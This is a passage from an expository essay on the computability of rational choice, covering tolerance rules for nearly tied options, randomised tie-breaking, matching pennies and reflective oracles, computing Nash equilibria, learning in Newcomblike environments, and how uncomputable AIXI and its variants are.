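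This result helps an agent that cares only whether its total reward exceeds a target. Suppose rewards may be −1, 0 or 1, the discount factor is 1/2 and the target is 1. With probability 1/2 the agent receives 1 and then 0 forever, so its total is exactly 1. Otherwise it always receives 0. A program that looks only at the first n rewards, and allows for any later ones, can never rule out a total above 1 in the first case. Its upper bound on the probability of success therefore stays at 1/2, though the true probability is 0. Bertrand and colleagues compute the probability that the total equals the target and subtract it, which brings the upper bound down to the true value. The agent can then approximate its expected utility and apply the tolerance rule.

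The tolerance rule also applies more widely than exact comparison when an agent sees only part of its environment. Latha, Žikelić and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs*, report that a program can approximate the best expected discounted reward to any precision in this setting. However, whether that reward exceeds a given fraction is only semi-decidable. Approximation works because the agent can ignore distant rewards, as with the discounted objectives described earlier.

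If the agent instead maximises its average reward over an infinite future, it cannot ignore distant rewards, because they alone determine the average. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that no program can approximate the best long-run average within a given tolerance for all such agents. The tolerance rule is therefore unreliable for these agents, because no general method can compute the fractions its first step needs.

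## Breaking ties by default, by chance and in games

Under the tolerance rule, an agent's choice between nearly equal actions depends on how their values happen to be rounded. A designer may prefer to name a default action in advance or let the agent choose at random. Either method loses little value if the agent acts alone, but the loss can be much larger if others respond to how the agent breaks ties.

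### Default actions

Suppose an agent follows the rule "take A unless B is shown to be better". Taken literally, this rule lets the agent take A only once it knows that no later round will favour B. In an exact tie the agent never learns this, so it waits forever.

The usual remedy is a time limit. If the comparison is still unresolved after n rounds, the agent takes A and loses at most 4 · 2^-n, because the comparison would already have detected a larger gap. With 20 rounds, the loss is below four millionths. The limit has to count rounds, not seconds, because an agent that has finished only one round by its deadline has ruled out only gaps greater than 2.

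This rule sometimes takes A when B is slightly better, but never takes B when A is better. That is useful if A is the safer action, such as leaving a machine switched off. The designer can also require B to be better by some margin m, which means comparing b with a + m. The rule still needs a time limit, because B may be better by exactly m.

### Choosing with a probability

Near the limit, two correct programs for the same utilities can still lead to different actions. MacIver avoids this in *Physical and Topological Limitations to Rational Choice* by replacing the choice with a probability. For any lotteries u and v, a function τ(u, v) gives the probability of choosing u, and τ(v, u) = 1 − τ(u, v), so τ(u, u) = 1/2. The function can vary continuously without being constant because the numbers from 0 to 1, unlike a set of separate answers, form a connected space.

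MacIver does not specify a function, but a simple one for two actions with utilities a and b is

p = 1/2 + (a − b)/(2ε), cut off at 0 and 1,

where p is the probability of taking A. With ε = 0.01 and A better by 0.002, the agent takes A with probability 0.6. Once A is better by 0.01 or more, it always takes A.

To find the largest expected loss, suppose A is better by d, where d is between 0 and ε. The agent takes B with probability 1/2 − d/(2ε) and then loses d, so its expected loss is

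d/2 − d²/(2ε).

The expected loss is largest at d = ε/2, where the agent takes the worse action a quarter of the time and the expected loss is ε/4 − ε/8 = ε/8. A single choice can still lose almost ε when d is close to ε.

A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes p more sensitive to errors. To know p to within 0.01, the agent must know a − b to within 0.02ε. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) uses the same ramp in a test of whether a predictor's forecasts match observed frequencies. The test counts forecasts within a given range and gives less weight to those near the ends of the range, so that the weights are computable.

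*Softmax*, a common rule in machine learning, gives A the probability

e^(a/T) / (e^(a/T) + e^(b/T)),

where T > 0 is the *temperature*. If A is better by d, the expected loss is d/(1 + e^(d/T)). This is largest when d is about 1.28T, where the agent takes the worse action 22% of the time and loses about 0.28T on average. A temperature of 0.45ε therefore has the same largest expected loss as the ramp. But softmax never rules an action out completely. At a gap of 10T it still takes the worse action about once in 22,000 choices. Its losses also grow with the number of actions: with one best action and 1,000 others that are all equally worse, the largest expected loss is about 4.4T.

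An observer learns more from random choice than from a default. Under the ramp rule, a − b = ε(2p − 1) whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1, so the observer can estimate the gap from how often the agent takes A. After 10,000 independent choices, the typical error is at most about 0.01ε. The observer still cannot confirm an exact tie, because no finite number of choices can establish that p is exactly 1/2.

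### Drawing the action

To turn p into an action, the agent can toss a fair coin repeatedly and read the results as the binary digits of a random number r between 0 and 1. It then takes A if r is less than p and B if r is greater.

After n rounds the agent knows r to within an interval of length 2^-n and p to within an interval twice as long. The chance that these intervals still overlap is at most 4 · 2^-n, or about one in 260,000 after 20 rounds. The agent needs at most four rounds on average. It fails to stop only if r equals p, which is possible but has probability 0. If p is 1/2, for example, the tosses might give 0.1000…, with every later digit 0.

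*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar procedure for any finite number of actions. This version needs only approximations from below to each action's probability. It stops with probability 1 if the probabilities add up to 1, but runs forever with probability 0.1 if they add up to 0.9.

If a cleverer procedure were certain to stop whatever the coin tosses, then for any given utilities some fixed number N of tosses would always be enough, by the same tree argument that gave a single horizon for reinforcement learning. The probability of choosing A would then be a whole number divided by 2^N. If this probability depends only on the utilities, it also varies continuously with them. A continuous quantity cannot move from one such fraction to another without passing through numbers that are not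 of this form, so the probability would have to be the same for all utilities. A rule that responds to the utilities therefore cannot be certain to stop, although a fair coin toss that ignores them is. Chance makes long delays rare but does not eliminate them, much as Lamport argued about noise.

### Matching pennies

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The first player wins a dollar if the coins match, and the second wins it if they differ. Let q be the probability that the second player shows heads. The first player then expects q dollars from heads and 1 − q from tails.

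A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. If q were above 1/2, the first player would always show heads, the second would respond by always showing tails, and q would be 0. If q were below 1/2, the same reasoning would make q equal to 1. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 1/2. By similar reasoning, the first player must also show heads half the time.

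At this equilibrium both players are exactly indifferent, but how they break the tie still matters. A first player who shows heads by default loses nothing as long as the opponent keeps mixing evenly. But an opponent who notices the habit will always show tails, and the first player's average winnings will fall from 50 cents to zero. Making the tolerance smaller does not prevent this, because the loss comes from the opponent's response and not from misjudging the utilities.

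A fair coin is not always the right way to break ties either. Suppose matching on heads pays the first player two dollars and all other payoffs stay the same. If the second player shows heads with probability q, the first player is now indifferent when 2q = 1 − q, so the second player must show heads a third of the time. The first player must still mix evenly. Each player's mixture depends on the other's payoffs, so no fixed way of breaking exact ties works in every game.

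The ramp rule comes close to an equilibrium because small differences in utility can determine the probability of each choice. If both players use it with ε = 0.1, their choices are consistent when the first shows heads with probability 0.517 and the second with probability 0.334. Neither player is exactly indifferent between heads and tails, but each loses at most ε/8, or 1.25 cents, compared with the best reply to the other.

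### Reflective oracles

In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) consider games between programs that can read each other's code. If both programs are deterministic, they can't both predict each other correctly and respond optimally, because one of them would always do better by switching. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, both run forever. A halting oracle doesn't help, because it can predict ordinary programs but not, in general, programs that use the oracle themselves.

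Their solution is an oracle for programs that may toss coins and consult the same oracle. Its input is a program M and a fraction p, and the question is whether M returns 1 with probability greater than p. Assume for now that M always returns 0 or 1, except perhaps with probability 0. The oracle is *reflective* if it meets these conditions:

- If M returns 1 with probability greater than p, the answer is yes.
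- If M returns 1 with probability less than p, the answer is no.
- If the probability is exactly p, the answer may be random, with any chance of yes.

The random answers prevent contradictions. For example, a program could query the oracle on whether its own probability of returning 1 is greater than 1/2, then return 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, it would be wrong, because the program would always return 0. If it always answered no, it would also be wrong, because the program would always return 1. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains that the only consistent oracle answers this query with a fair coin toss. The program then returns 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the only case where the oracle may answer randomly.

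The coin need not be fair for other programs. If the program queries the oracle about 1/3 instead of 1/2, the oracle must return yes with probability 2/3, so that the program returns 1 with probability 1/3.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between actions 0 and 1, with expected utilities u₀ and u₁ between 0 and 1. It writes a program E that returns 1 with probability

(u₁ − u₀ + 1)/2

and asks whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If the answer is yes, it takes action 1, and otherwise action 0. With u₀ = 1 and u₁ = 0.75, E returns 1 with probability 0.375, so the agent takes action 0. If the utilities are equal, the answer may be random, but both actions are then best. With more actions, the agent compares each new one with the best so far.

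E on its own is the ramp rule with ε = 1, which often picks the worse action. The oracle turns this gradual rule into an exact choice. It implements LLPO, since each answer identifies an action at least as good as the other. An agent that repeats the question and gets both answers knows that the utilities are equal, which it could not have learned from any approximation. But the oracle may also give the same answer every time in a tie, so repeating the question does not always reveal one.

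Fallenstein and colleagues prove that when several such agents play a game, they play a Nash equilibrium exactly when the oracle is reflective on the questions they ask. In matching pennies, for example, the oracle has to answer each player's question with a fair coin toss. Every equilibrium of such a game also comes from some reflective oracle. Suppose two players each earn 2 if both choose X, 1 if both choose Y, and otherwise nothing. One oracle makes both choose X, another makes both choose Y, and another makes each choose X with probability 1/3. Sharing an oracle therefore coordinates the players, so it is a strong assumption that they share one. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general, but suggest that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture.

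### Can a program compute a reflective oracle?

Fallenstein and colleagues use a generalisation of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to compute one. They also give a more elementary proof for a finite set of n questions. If the programs consult the oracle only about questions in the set, and at most B times each, a game with n(2B + 1) players has equilibria that supply all the answers. Some players represent the answers, and others play variants of matching pennies that force copies of those players to use the same probabilities.

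*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) showed that at least one full reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can make successive guesses that converge to the probability of each answer. Wyeth and colleagues extend this result from programs with two possible outputs to programs with any finite number of outputs. Not every reflective oracle is limit-computable, because when a program never returns anything, the oracle may assign any probabilities to the possible outputs, and these choices can encode uncomputable information.

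Wyeth and colleagues use the oracle to study players who must learn how their opponents behave. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a large class of strategies that contains a best reply for each player, even when the player gives some probability to every strategy in the class. Strategies that consult a reflective oracle form such a class. Wyeth and colleagues prove that some limit-computable strategies learn to play well in every computable game, even if the players do not know the rules at first. For every ε > 0, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best reply approaches 1.

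Exact ties are central to an objection by Foster and Young. In matching pennies, rational players randomise only if they value heads and tails exactly equally. If someone adds a small random real number to the payoffs, an exact tie has probability 0. The players then stop randomising and either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting does not allow arbitrary real-valued changes to the payoffs, and that the oracle's free choices about programs that never halt can make the two values exactly equal. This answers the objection within the theory, but it also shows how much the result relies on the oracle to produce ties that would be a coincidence elsewhere.

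Meulemans and colleagues propose a narrower oracle, which answers questions only about the forecasts of one predictor and does not assign outputs to programs that never halt. The tradeoff is that programs may consult it only a limited number of times, so agents can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. This oracle may also answer randomly at the threshold.

Ordinary coin tosses cannot replace either oracle. *Computable Countermarkets and the Limits of Universal Trading* (2026) notes that reflective oracles change the model of computation, whereas ordinary randomisation does not allow exact prediction of every opponent's next move.

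### How uncomputable are Nash equilibria?

Finding an equilibrium of a single finite game takes much less than a reflective oracle. If all payoffs are whole numbers, ordinary algorithms can find one, though probably not efficiently for large games. If payoffs can be any real numbers, no program can find one for every game, since the problem includes choosing between two actions that may be tied.

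With two players there is a further difficulty. In matching pennies, let a match on heads pay the first player s and a match on tails pay t, where neither is negative. The first player is indifferent when sq = t(1 − q), that is, when

(s + t) · q = t.

If s and t are both 0, every q satisfies the equation. Otherwise q must be t/(s + t), which is 2/3 if t is twice s and 1/3 if s is twice t, however small s and t are. A program that has computed only that s and t are close to 0 cannot determine which q to approximate.

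This difficulty is typical. Crook and Pauly compare finding an equilibrium with solving bx = a for x between 0 and 1 without knowing whether b is 0. If b is 0, any x in that range counts as a solution. Pauly had shown that finding an equilibrium of a two-player game is exactly as hard as solving finitely many such equations at once. For more players, Crook and Pauly prove that solving two batches of these equations is enough to find an equilibrium, where the equations in the second batch may depend on the solutions to the first. They suspect that one batch is enough but have not proved it.

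The classification has several consequences for what programs can do:

- If a game has only one equilibrium, a program can compute it.
- If a player's payoff is the same in every equilibrium, a program can compute that payoff even if it cannot find an equilibrium. This is the difference between the best value and the best action again.
- A program that may start over finitely many times can find an equilibrium, and the size of the game limits how many restarts it needs.
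- A program that tosses coins can find an equilibrium with positive probability. It can either notice whenever a guess was wrong or guarantee a minimum chance of success that depends only on the size of the game, but not both.

Crook and Pauly see a problem for the view that rational players will reach an equilibrium. If each player could compute their own equilibrium strategy, the players together could compute an equilibrium, but no method can do that for every game. I think this is a serious objection to exact equilibrium as a prediction, but a weak one to approximate equilibrium. If a program replaces every payoff with a fraction within ε/2 of it and finds an equilibrium of the resulting game, no player can gain more than ε in the original game by deviating from that equilibrium.

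### Learning when the environment responds

An agent's environment may also respond to its habits without being a rational opponent. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose rewards depend on both the action they take and their *policy*, the probabilities with which they choose actions. In the paper's example, careful driving may look best for a self-driving car in a trial where other drivers do not know what to expect, but those drivers may cut in more often once they learn that such cars are timid.

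The learners estimate the value of each action from experience and increasingly choose the one with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues call a policy *ratifiable* if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the agent follows that policy. They prove that if such a learner settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, that policy is ratifiable. Otherwise a better action would eventually have the highest estimate, and the learner would change its policy.

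A ratifiable policy need not be the best one. In one version of Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking one, whatever the boxes contain. But a policy of always taking one box earns 10, while always taking both earns 5. Only the second policy is ratifiable, so it is the only one the learner can settle on.

Another example, Death in Damascus, needs an exact tie. Death predicts the agent's policy and goes to Damascus or Aleppo with the same probabilities as the agent. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 otherwise. If it goes to Damascus with probability p, Damascus is worth 10(1 − p) and Aleppo is worth 10p. The only ratifiable policy is p = 1/2, which is also the best and earns 5 on average.

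An *epsilon-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest estimate, except for a small chance of trying another. It breaks ties by always favouring one action, so it cannot settle on an even mix. A learner that goes to one city 99% of the time earns 20 · 0.99 · 0.01, or about 0.2, far less than an even mix would earn. Switching its favourite city doesn't help, because Death predicts the switch.

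Softmax can do better if its temperature T falls slowly enough. Bell and colleagues tested it on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo pays 5 instead of 0. The only ratifiable policy is then to go to Aleppo with probability 2/3, and softmax learners reliably approached it in simulations that met this condition. Softmax gives one of two actions a probability of 2/3 when its estimated value is higher by T · ln 2, or about 0.69T. As T approaches 0, this gap shrinks to 0 while the probability stays at 2/3, so the learner approaches an exact tie without having to detect one.

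Bell and colleagues mostly assume that rewards vary continuously with the policy, partly because a predictor can estimate an agent's probabilities by sampling but may be unable to extract them exactly from its code. This assumption guarantees that a ratifiable policy exists, but not that an agent will learn it. In one of their problems, which has three actions, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability, and learning pushes a softmax policy away from that mixture whenever it comes close. A softmax learner that keeps trying all three actions, and whose temperature falls to zero, will with probability 1 never settle on a policy.

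The same may happen in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a loss −10 and a draw 0, and the opponent uses the same probabilities as the learner. In simulations, epsilon-greedy learners kept switching from one favourite action to another, staying with each for longer and longer. Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooling softmax learners never settle in this game either.

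## How computable are idealised universal agents such as AIXI?

Learners like these estimate an action's value by trying it. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a theoretical agent that instead calculates the value by averaging over every environment that a program could simulate. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes AIXI as the upper limit of a measure of intelligence. Other agents can get more reward in particular environments, but none gets more on average when simpler environments are given more weight. No program can run AIXI exactly. Two reasons are that actions can tie in value and that a program can approximate AIXI's probabilities only from below.

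### How AIXI chooses an action

At each step AIXI takes an action a and receives a percept e, which consists of an observation and a reward r. It treats its environment as an unknown program that reads the actions and outputs the percepts. A program q that is l(q) bits long starts with the weight 2^-l(q), so each extra bit halves the weight. For any history h of actions and percepts, let w(h) be the total weight of the programs that respond to the actions in h with exactly the percepts in h. If AIXI takes action a after h, the probability of percept e is

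P(e | h, a) = w(hae) / w(h),

where hae is the history h followed by a and e. The value of the action is

V(h, a) = Σ P(e | h, a) · (r + max V(hae, a′)), summed over all percepts e.

The maximum is over the next action a′, and V is 0 after the planning horizon ends. If the horizon is infinite, AIXI discounts later rewards so that their total stays finite. AIXI takes an action with the highest value.

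Suppose only two programs fit the history so far, with weights 1/8 and 1/32. The first gives a reward of 1 after action A and 0 after action B, and the second does the opposite. Their probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, so with one step to go, the expected reward is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. If the agent takes A and receives 0, it discards the first program.

### Approximation from below

We can approximate w(h) by running all programs in parallel on the actions in h and adding 2^-l(q) once a program q has output all the percepts in h. The total never decreases, and it approaches w(h). But no general method can compute how much the programs still running will add, as is also true when approximating the probability that a random program halts.

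No algorithm can compute these weights. Leike and Hutter (2017), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, show this for the simpler task of predicting a sequence of bits, where the weight of a string is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with it. If these weights were computable, a program could use them to print a sequence in which each bit had a predicted probability of at most 50%. The first t bits would then have a weight of at most 2^-t, which shrinks to zero as t grows. But that program has a fixed positive weight, which counts towards the weight of the first t bits for every t, so their weight cannot shrink to zero.

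The probability P(e | h, a) is even harder to approximate because it is a ratio of two such weights. A program that finishes late may raise both the numerator and the denominator, or only the denominator, so the estimate can rise or fall. The estimate converges, so the probability is limit-computable, but the intermediate estimates are not even reliable lower bounds.

### Comparing two lower bounds

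An agent with only rising lower bounds may be unable to confirm that a sure option beats a gamble, as in the earlier example where a random program controls the button. This can happen even when the difference is large. Suppose action A is worth 1/2, and the lower bound on action B is 1/4 until some machine M halts and 3/4 afterwards. If M never halts, A is better by 1/4, but the agent cannot in general confirm this. Strict preference is therefore no longer semi-decidable.

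To establish that A is strictly better than B, the agent must find a fraction q that is less than A's utility and at least as large as B's. It can confirm that q is less than A's utility by waiting for A's lower bound to pass q. If B's lower bound passes q, the agent knows that q is too small, but it can never confirm that q is large enough, because B's lower bound might still pass q later.

The *arithmetical hierarchy* classifies questions by how many such claims they stack on top of each other:

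- A question is **Σ1** if it has the form "is there a k such that …?", where a program can check each k. These are the semi-decidable questions.
- A question is **Σ2** if it has the form "is there a j such that for every k …?". The question whether A is strictly better has this form when the agent has only lower bounds.
- **Π1** and **Π2** questions are the opposites of these. A question is **Δ1** if it is both Σ1 and Π1, and **Δ2** if it is both Σ2 and Π2. Higher levels follow the same pattern.

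Δ1 questions are decidable. Δ2 questions are limit-computable, meaning that a program's guesses eventually settle on the right answer. In the example with M, the agent can guess that A is better and revise that guess if M halts.

Guessing also fails for other comparisons. Suppose a process rings a bell from time to time, and after n rings the lower bound on A's value is 1 − 2^-(n+1) and the lower bound on B's is 1 − 2^-n. A is strictly better if the bell eventually stops ringing, but both actions are worth 1 if it rings forever. Deciding whether A is strictly better therefore means deciding whether the bell rings only finitely often, and no program's guesses settle on the right answer for every such process.

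With a halting oracle, the agent could check whether the lower bound on an action's utility will ever pass a given fraction, and so compute each utility to any accuracy. Strict preference would then be semi-decidable relative to the oracle, but ties would still be impossible to confirm in general, as in the original comparison problem.

### How far AIXI is from computable

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) places different versions of the agent in this hierarchy. For each version, the table gives a level at which a suitable policy exists. A Δ1 policy is computable and a Δ2 policy is limit-computable.

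| Agent with an infinite horizon | Always takes a best action | Stays within ε of the best |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable and never ends | Δ2 | Δ1 |
| AIXI, counting every reward it receives | Δ3 | Δ2 |
| AIXI, counting only rewards in histories that never end | Δ4 | Δ3 |

The two columns differ because of ties. An agent that breaks ties by a fixed order of preference among the actions takes A if A is strictly better than every action ahead of it in the order and at least as good as every action behind it. If the values are at level Δn, the first condition is Σn and the second is Πn, so the two together are Δn+1.

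A tolerance removes this extra level, even if the agent's estimates converge at an unknown rate. The agent can start with any action and switch only when another action's current estimate is ahead by more than ε/2. Once every estimate is within ε/8 of its limit, each switch gains more than ε/4 in true value, so the agent eventually stops switching, and its final action is within 3ε/4 of the best. Leike and Hutter's proof bounds only the loss from a single action, but shrinking the tolerance at each step, as before, keeps the total loss within ε without changing the level.

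One of their constructions shows how hard it can be to detect an exact tie. The agent knows its environment, but a program can approximate the environment's probabilities only from below. After the agent reads a number n, action β pays 1 at every later step. Action α does the same only if every one of infinitely many searches succeeds, and otherwise pays less on average. For example, the ith search might look for two primes that are greater than i and differ by 2. Then α is as good as β exactly if there are infinitely many such pairs, so if the agent must take α in a tie, its choice reveals whether there are.

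This example depends entirely on the tie-breaking rule, because an agent that always took β would also be optimal, without calculating anything. But freedom to break ties either way does not help in general. The earlier proof that no program can always find a best action still works if every program in it may use a halting oracle. The utilities in the proof are then limit-computable, and no limit-computable rule picks a best action every time.

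The levels in the table are upper bounds, and only some of the matching lower bounds have been proved. Leike and Hutter state in their abstract that AIXI is not limit-computable. They prove this for the version in the last row, given a suitable choice of the programming language that determines the weights. For the version in the middle row, they prove only that AIXI is not computable.

### What a tolerance cannot fix

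That weaker result has nothing to do with ties. Suppose some program computed AIXI's actions.

1. An environment could then run that program. Let it pay 0 for as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and 1 at every step after the agent first does anything else.
2. This environment is computable, so it has some weight c > 0 in AIXI's calculations.
3. In this environment AIXI receives 0 forever, and its expected reward from carrying on approaches 0.
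4. Any other action would pay 1 at every later step in this environment, so its expected value is at least c, on a scale from 0 to 1.
5. Eventually the expected reward from carrying on falls below c. AIXI should then do something else, which contradicts the assumption that it was carrying on as AIXI would.

For some programming languages, even an AIXI with a tolerance of 1/9 has to solve the halting problem. Leike and Hutter build an environment in which, after the agent has read a number n, action α yields a reward of 1/2 forever. Action β yields a reward of 1 forever if the nth program halts, and otherwise the environment stops responding. They choose a language that gives this environment so much weight that the right action is better by at least 1/8. As with long-run average rewards, no program can compute the fractions that the tolerance rule needs.

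Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent must be limit-computable to guide practical research, because a program can then keep improving its answer for as long as it runs. AIXI meets this standard if its actions only need to be within a given tolerance of optimal. The standard is low, though, because there is no guarantee that the program's answer is any good at the time it is stopped.

AIXI also falls outside the range of environments it considers. Meulemans and colleagues point out that an environment containing another AIXI has probabilities that no program can approximate from below, so AIXI gives it no weight. This is one motivation for the reflective oracles described earlier.

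### Environments that end

The difference between the last two rows of the table comes from programs that stop responding. Such a program may output ten percepts and then run forever without producing an eleventh. The probabilities of the possible next percepts then add up to less than 1, and the designer has to decide how to interpret the missing probability.

Hutter's 2005 definition of value adds up the rewards in complete histories of length m and then lets m grow. If an environment ends before step m, the rewards it has already given are not counted. Suppose action α gives a reward of 1 and the environment then ends, while action β gives 0.01 and the environment continues forever with no further reward. The value of α is then 0, so the agent takes β. Leike and Hutter conclude that this version of AIXI does not maximise expected reward.

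They prefer to count each reward when it arrives, as the formula at the start of this section does. Since rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can only add to the total, so lower bounds on the weights give lower bounds on the total. Under the older definition, looking further ahead can also reduce the total, because more environments will have ended. The agent then needs the limit of a sequence that can fall as well as rise, and it can approximate each term only from below. This adds one more level, unless the agent has a fixed finite lifetime.

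Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reconsider the missing probability for agents that maximise any continuous utility function of their history, not just a sum of rewards. They require continuity because otherwise there may be no best policy. For example, suppose first pressing the earlier button at step t gives a utility of 1 − 1/t, and never pressing it gives 0. Waiting one more step before pressing is then always better, so no policy is best.

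One interpretation is that the missing probability is the chance that the agent dies. The designer must then assign a utility to every history that breaks off. The other is that the history continues but the agent has no idea how. Its beliefs then correspond to a set of probability distributions, each of which divides the missing probability differently among the possible continuations.

To get a single number from this set, Wyeth and Hutter use the *Choquet integral*. For a utility function u that is never negative, it is

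∫ ν(u ≥ b) db, for b from 0 upwards,

where ν(u ≥ b) is the probability that the agent can definitely assign to a utility of at least b. Suppose this is 0.5 for a utility of 1 and 0.3 for a utility of 0.2, while 0.2 is missing and the worst possible utility is 0. For b up to 0.2, the agent can count on a probability of 0.8, and for b between 0.2 and 1, on 0.5. The integral is 0.2 · 0.8 + 0.8 · 0.5 = 0.56. This is what the agent would expect if all the missing probability went to the worst outcome, and in general the integral equals the lowest expected utility over the whole set of distributions.

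If rewards are never negative and a reward of 0 is possible, this worst case is the same as death with no further reward, and the integral gives the usual value that counts each reward when it arrives. The two readings can give different values if every possible reward is positive. In an example from the paper, action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 gives a reward of 2, but each time there is an even chance that the environment ends first. The reward at step t is weighted by 2^-t, so always taking action 1 has a value of 1. Always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3 if ending means death. If ending means ignorance, its value is 4/3, because the worst continuation still gives a reward of 1 at every step. The supposedly pessimistic agent, which treats ending as ignorance, therefore prefers the risky action 2, while an agent that treats ending as death prefers action 1.

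The worst-case reading has better computability properties. If a program can approximate a continuous utility function and the environment's probabilities from below, it can also approximate the Choquet integral and the highest value any policy achieves from below. After any finite history, the agent is guaranteed at least the utility of the worst continuation, and this guarantee never falls as the history gets longer. The death reading lacks this property in general. If rewards are negative, for example, discovering more probability can lower the expected utility.

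This does not make an exact choice any easier, because the agent still has to compare values that it can approximate only from below, as in the bell example. Better computability also does not show that the worst-case reading is right. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to coincide with death, but they concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism.

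### A variant with computable values

Katayama avoids missing probability by replacing AIXI's programs with programs in a language where every program stops, such as a typed lambda calculus. The agent can then run each candidate environment and check whether it fits the history. There are infinitely many candidates, but their total weight is known, so the agent can calculate how much weight remains for those it has not yet run. With bounded rewards and a finite horizon, it can therefore compute the value of every action to any desired accuracy.

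The final argmax is still not computable when values tie. An older variant, AIXItl, avoids this difficulty by limiting both the length of the programs and their running time. It considers only finitely many programs, so if rewards are fractions, all values are fractions too and the agent can compare them exactly. Katayama wants to keep programs of every length, and changes their weights instead. Each program q gets the weight

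2^-l(q) · (1 − δ · d(q)),

where d(q) is a random real number between 0 and 1 and δ is tiny, for instance 2^-64. With probability 1, no two actions then have exactly the same value, and the comparison algorithm always stops.

This works because the language can express conditions. For any two actions A and B, some program fits the history and gives more reward after A than after B, whatever the agent does later. Changing this program's weight changes the values of A and B by different amounts. With all other weights fixed, at most one choice of this weight makes A and B tie, and a random number has probability 0 of equalling it.

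The method makes ties improbable, but telling nearly tied actions apart can still take a long time. If two actions would have tied under the original weights, the random changes separate them by at most about 2^-64 on a scale from 0 to 1. To detect such a gap, the agent generally has to run enough programs to account for all but about 2^-64 of the total weight. Katayama suggests that an agent with a deadline choose at random among the actions that are best to the accuracy it has reached, which is the tolerance rule with a different way of breaking ties.

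The agent also leaves out some environments, because a language in which every program stops cannot express every computation that stops. In particular, such a language cannot express its own interpreter. Katayama's agent has to interpret the whole language, so its list of environments would generally omit any that contained a copy of the agent, as with AIXI. Katayama considers the restriction acceptable because the real world does not have to complete an unlimited computation within a single step. A physical computer can still run indefinitely over many steps.

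### Unbounded utility

All these agents have bounded rewards. Without a bound, there may be no finite expected utilities to compare. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) proves that the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined under three assumptions. First, the agent gives each computable environment a positive probability, and a program can calculate a positive lower limit on this probability from the environment's code. Second, utility depends only on the agent's percepts. Third, the utility function is *computably unbounded* from above, which means that for any number N, a program can find a finite series of percepts that guarantees a utility of at least N.

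The proof constructs environments whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink.

1. Take any program that outputs a number N. Turn it into an environment that first repeats the percepts the agent has already seen and then delivers a series worth at least N, whatever the agent does.
2. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs. This function exceeds every computable function infinitely often. If it did not, a program could compute a number larger than its own output.
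3. The environments built from the first n programs all have a probability of at least 1/g(n), for some computable function g.
4. By step 2, B(n) is at least g(n) for infinitely many n. Each time, some environment has a utility of at least B(n) and a probability of at least 1/g(n), so it contributes at least 1 to the expected utility.

A sum with infinitely many terms of at least 1 does not converge. Individual terms can far exceed 1, since a program a few hundred bits long can output 10^(10^100), while a weight of 2^-300 is about 10^-90.

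Experience cannot rule out these environments, because they agree with everything the agent has seen so far. They also ignore its actions, so they affect every policy. Comparing two policies then means comparing infinity with infinity, or one undefined sum with another. More precision, a halting oracle or a tolerance cannot help, because the difference in expected utility is undefined. If utility is unbounded from below instead, every policy has an expected utility of minus infinity or an undefined one.

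De Blanc considers the assumption about percepts the most questionable, since it is like assuming that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. A designer can avoid the theorem by bounding the utility function, as Hutter does for AIXI's rewards. A designer can also make an environment's probability fall with its program's running time. In that case, no program can compute a lower bound on the probability from the code alone, so the third step of the proof fails. Expected utilities may still diverge if utility grows fast enough.

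## Which arguments about AI as a utility maximiser depend on exact comparison

The fact that AIXI is an uncomputable ideal suggests that no program can be fully rational. *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues for this. In classical game theory, a rational agent always chooses the option that is best by its own preferences. Suppose we ask such an agent whether a given program ever halts, and pay it more for the right answer than for the wrong one. It will always answer correctly, so it solves the halting problem. No program can do that, so any program that implements a decision theory must sometimes choose badly.

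The argument is valid, but this agent fails for a different reason from an agent that compares computable utilities. Let the answer "yes" be worth 1 if M halts and 0 if it never does, and let "no" be worth the reverse. Each payoff is a whole number, so it is computable on its own, but no single program can approximate the payoff of "yes" to within 1/4 for every M, because that program would decide whether M halts. The agent therefore lacks the numbers it is supposed to compare, and it loses the whole payoff if it answers wrongly.

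In the earlier choice between 0.5 and 0.5 + x, where x is 2^-k if M halts at step k and 0 if it never halts, one program can approximate both utilities for every M. Always finding the best option still requires solving the halting problem, but an agent that runs M for 20 steps, and takes the first option if M has not halted by then, loses less than one millionth of a unit of utility. So if a single program can compute the utilities in every problem the agent may face, a decision theory can be both computable and within any chosen ε of rational.

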